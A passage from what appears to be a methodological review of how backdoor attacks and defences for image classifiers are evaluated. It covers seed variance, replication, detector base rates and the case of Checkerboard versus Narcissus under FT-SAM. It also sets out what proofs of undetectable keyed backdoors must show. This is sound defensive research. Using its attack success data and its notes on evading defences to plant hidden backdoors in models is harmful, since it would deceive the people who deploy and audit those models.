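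### Repeats and replication

An attack may do well in a single training run by luck. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained WaNet with five seeds, its ASR varied by 36 percentage points. A proper repeat involves choosing new pictures to poison, training a new model and running the defence again, because rerunning only the defence leaves out much of the variation.

An attack's high success rate may depend on an easy target class or a network that happens to suit the trigger. Yang and colleagues tried all ten CIFAR-10 classes as targets, and Checkerboard's mean ASR was 93.04%, close to the 95.72% for their default class. The choice of network mattered far more. ViT-Small seemed fairly resistant when they trained it from scratch on CIFAR-10. But when they fine-tuned Swin-T, another transformer, on IN-100 after pretraining on ImageNet, the ASR was 79.21%, almost as high as the 82.13% for a convolutional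 ResNet-50 under the same conditions. The apparent resistance probably had more to do with training a transformer on a small data set than with transformers in general.

Independent replication guards against choices that nobody thought to report. Xu, Xu and Zhu tested ordinary fine-tuning against BadNets in BackdoorBench and in their own code. In BackdoorBench, fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 5% or less in all 11 runs. In their own code, it did so in only one of eight runs, and the average remaining ASR was 37%. The networks and poisoning rates differed somewhat, but a researcher could have chosen either set-up in good faith, and the two would have led to opposite conclusions about fine-tuning.

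Abad and colleagues recommend that every attack and defence paper come with source code, as about 80% of the papers they reviewed do. Shared code makes replication easier, but it also spreads mistakes. The learning-rate problem was in a public configuration file, and Xu, Xu and Zhu found two defence papers, out of 48 they read, whose claims of no accuracy loss depend decisively on the affected models. A replication that reuses the original code should therefore change at least the training recipe.

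### Counting what a detector finds

A detector's percentages can be hard to interpret when very few pictures are poisoned. Suppose 20 of the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10 are poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean ones. It flags 18 poisoned pictures and about 500 clean ones, so only one flagged picture in 29 is poisoned. If 2,500 pictures were poisoned, the same detector would flag 2,250 of them and 475 clean ones, so more than four in five flagged pictures would be poisoned.

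For a defender who deletes everything flagged, losing 500 clean pictures out of 50,000 matters less than missing two poisoned ones. A single poisoned picture was enough to give Checkerboard an ASR of 74.41%, so a catch rate of 90% could still leave a working backdoor. The only way to find out is to retrain on the remaining pictures and measure the ASR again.

Small numbers also make the catch rate itself uncertain. PoisonSpot's catch rate of 5% against Checkerboard amounts to one picture in 20. If the true chance of catching each picture is p, a 95% interval runs from the p at which catching one or more would have a probability of only 2.5% to the p at which catching one or none would:

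1 − (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.1%

(1 − p)²⁰ + 20p(1 − p)¹⁹ = 0.025, so p ≈ 25%

If a detector catches one of 20 poisoned samples, its true detection rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 25%. Even if it catches none of the 20, its true rate could be as high as 17%.

Yang and colleagues say their results are averages over five runs. If that applies here, the 5% might mean five catches among 100 pictures, which would narrow the interval to roughly 2% to 11%. That assumes the catches are independent, which is doubtful for pictures that went into the same model. Raw counts for each run would settle the matter. The false-alarm rate of 73.84% does not have this problem, because it comes from almost 50,000 clean pictures.

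### Checkerboard and Narcissus under FT-SAM

Two published results seem to show that Checkerboard is far more robust than Narcissus. Both come from ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 and repaired with FT-SAM.

| | Checkerboard | Narcissus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASR before FT-SAM | 95.72% | 99.64% |
| ASR after FT-SAM | 94.81% | 23.98% |
| Clean accuracy after FT-SAM | 94.54% | 91.76% |
| Poisoned pictures | 20 | 2,500 |
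| Clean pictures the defender had | 2,500 | 500 |
| Pixel limit in training | 10/255 | 16/255 |

The Checkerboard figures come from Yang and colleagues and the Narcissus figures from Xu, Liu and colleagues. They can't be compared fairly because the conditions differ in ways that probably have opposite effects. The defender who faced Checkerboard had five times as much clean data, which should make the repair easier. But FT-SAM works on the weights, and 20 poisoned pictures may leave a fainter trace there than 2,500 do. Tajalli and colleagues found that Narcissus's trace was much smaller at a poisoning rate of 0.3% than at 5%. These two results don't show which effect is larger.

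The set-up can matter a lot, even for a single attack. After FT-SAM, Narcissus had an ASR of 23.98% on CIFAR-10, 54.55% on GTSRB traffic signs and 83.37% on ImageNet200. The ImageNet200 test used a different network, a shortened version of FT-SAM and, because there are 200 classes, a poisoning rate of at most 0.5%. The gap between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet200 figures is nearly as wide as the gap between the two attacks.

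Giving Narcissus 20 pictures as well would not solve the problem. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, its ASR with 20 pictures was 0.53% without any defence, so FT-SAM would have had no working backdoor to remove.

A better experiment would test both attacks with 2,500 poisoned pictures each, and again with the smallest number at which both exceed an ASR of 90% before any defence. The pixel limit, the strength of the trigger at test time and the training recipe would stay the same throughout. With five seeds, that means 20 backdoored models plus five matching clean ones. FT-SAM would repair one copy of each model with 500 clean pictures and another with 2,500. These 50 repairs would take a modest amount of computing for CIFAR-10. It would also be useful to test Checkerboard with 20 poisoned pictures against a defender with 500 clean ones.

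If Checkerboard stayed above 90% with 2,500 pictures while Narcissus dropped sharply, the pattern itself would explain the difference. If both dropped sharply at 2,500 but survived at the lower number, the small poisoning rate would be the better explanation. Checkerboard would still have the advantage of working with very few pictures, but that is separate from whether it survives FT-SAM.

### What a keyed design must show in addition

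Claims about the ASR or clean accuracy of a keyed backdoor need the same evidence as those about any other backdoor. A claim that the backdoor is undetectable, or that outsiders can't make triggers, also depends on a mathematical assumption. The designers have to state that assumption for the sizes they use. Otherwise, they may claim security for a small problem when only a large one is secure. For example, Kaneko's hard rule, with only 16 numbers, is too small to support a cryptographic claim.

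A proof of undetectability also has to specify the reference model, which is the clean model that a tester should be unable to distinguish from the backdoored one. A proof can be correct and still use a clean model that hardly anyone would have built. For example, the ReLU construction by Goldwasser and colleagues assumes an untrained first layer.

Finally, someone should try to break the assumption that the attack relies on. For the ReLU construction, they would use the best known algorithms to search the weights of a network of the proposed size for a hidden direction with extra variance. For a signature, they would try to copy it from one triggered picture to another, which the image attack by Ngo and colleagues would apparently not withstand. Running Neural Cleanse on either would be a much weaker test because it would not test the assumption.

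Such experiments can refute a claim of undetectability, but only a proof can establish it. If a test labels 10 of 20 models correctly, as guessing would, its true accuracy could still be between about 27% and 73%. With 10,000 models, the margin would shrink to about one percentage point either way, which is still far more than the "negligible" advantage the definition allows.

### Other guidance, and where it disagrees

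*Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (Yasur, Lederer and colleagues, 2026), an *IEEE Access* survey of 18 methods, proposes a standardised reporting framework to make studies more reproducible, comparable and consistent. The criteria above share that aim but also require new experiments. For example, complete reporting would reveal that the two FT-SAM results came from different conditions, but someone would still have to do the missing runs. The survey covers clean-label data poisoning of image classifiers, so the extra demands on keyed designs are outside its scope.

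*Meta-Research on Backdoors* (2026), a preprint about models that combine pictures and text, sets five requirements for benchmarks:

- public data sets with fixed splits
- an explicit account of what the attacker can do
- tests of new defences against established kinds of attack
- tests at every stage from pretraining to use
- common measures that include accuracy and computing cost, ideally averaged over several seeds

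These overlap with the criteria on access, budgets and repeats, but none of the five requires an adaptive defender or a check that each defence works. The preprint found that 14 of 16 papers used their own data sets and that only a quarter justified their assumptions about the attacker. It also argues that contradictory results for the attack BadCLIP come from incompatible tests, and that the reported gains in robustness largely disappear when the data and prompts are identical, but it gives no figures for this.

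Not all researchers agree that evaluations should assume a fixed attacker. Abad and colleagues deliberately let each defence keep its own assumptions instead of following a single threat model. That makes sense for a broad survey of defences, but readers can't use the results to rank attacks that need different kinds of access.

Researchers also disagree about which defences deserve priority. Xu, Liu and colleagues want testing against defences that work on the weights to become standard. Abad and colleagues think the field already focuses too much on finished models, when defences at earlier stages can be more effective. The right priority depends on the attack, because someone who downloads a model has only the weights to work with, while a victim of data poisoning can start with the training set.

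Even a large study can still have these problems. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) reports 122,236 experiments with 16 methods, and it gives the defender three amounts of data, which few studies do. But its lowest poisoning rate is 1%, or 500 pictures on a data set the size of CIFAR-10, and only one of its eight attacks, SIG, keeps the labels correct. It also uses BackdoorBench's default attack settings, so its WaNet, Bpp and IAD models may be undertrained as Xu, Xu and Zhu describe. BackdoorBench's rating of defences would hide this undertraining because it counts any gain in accuracy as zero, whereas Xu, Xu and Zhu report gains as well as losses.

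The hardest conflict to resolve is between fixed benchmarks and adaptive tests. Abbasi and colleagues list the lack of standardised benchmarks across vision tasks as one of the field's main gaps, and a fixed benchmark allows comparisons between papers written years apart. But once the list of defences is public, attackers can design around it, as Grond's designers did when they built a pruning step into its training. An adaptive test avoids this problem, but its result depends on the defender's skill and effort. Researchers proposing an attack could first report its results on the fixed benchmark, then give an outside group an agreed amount of time and computing power to try to defeat it.
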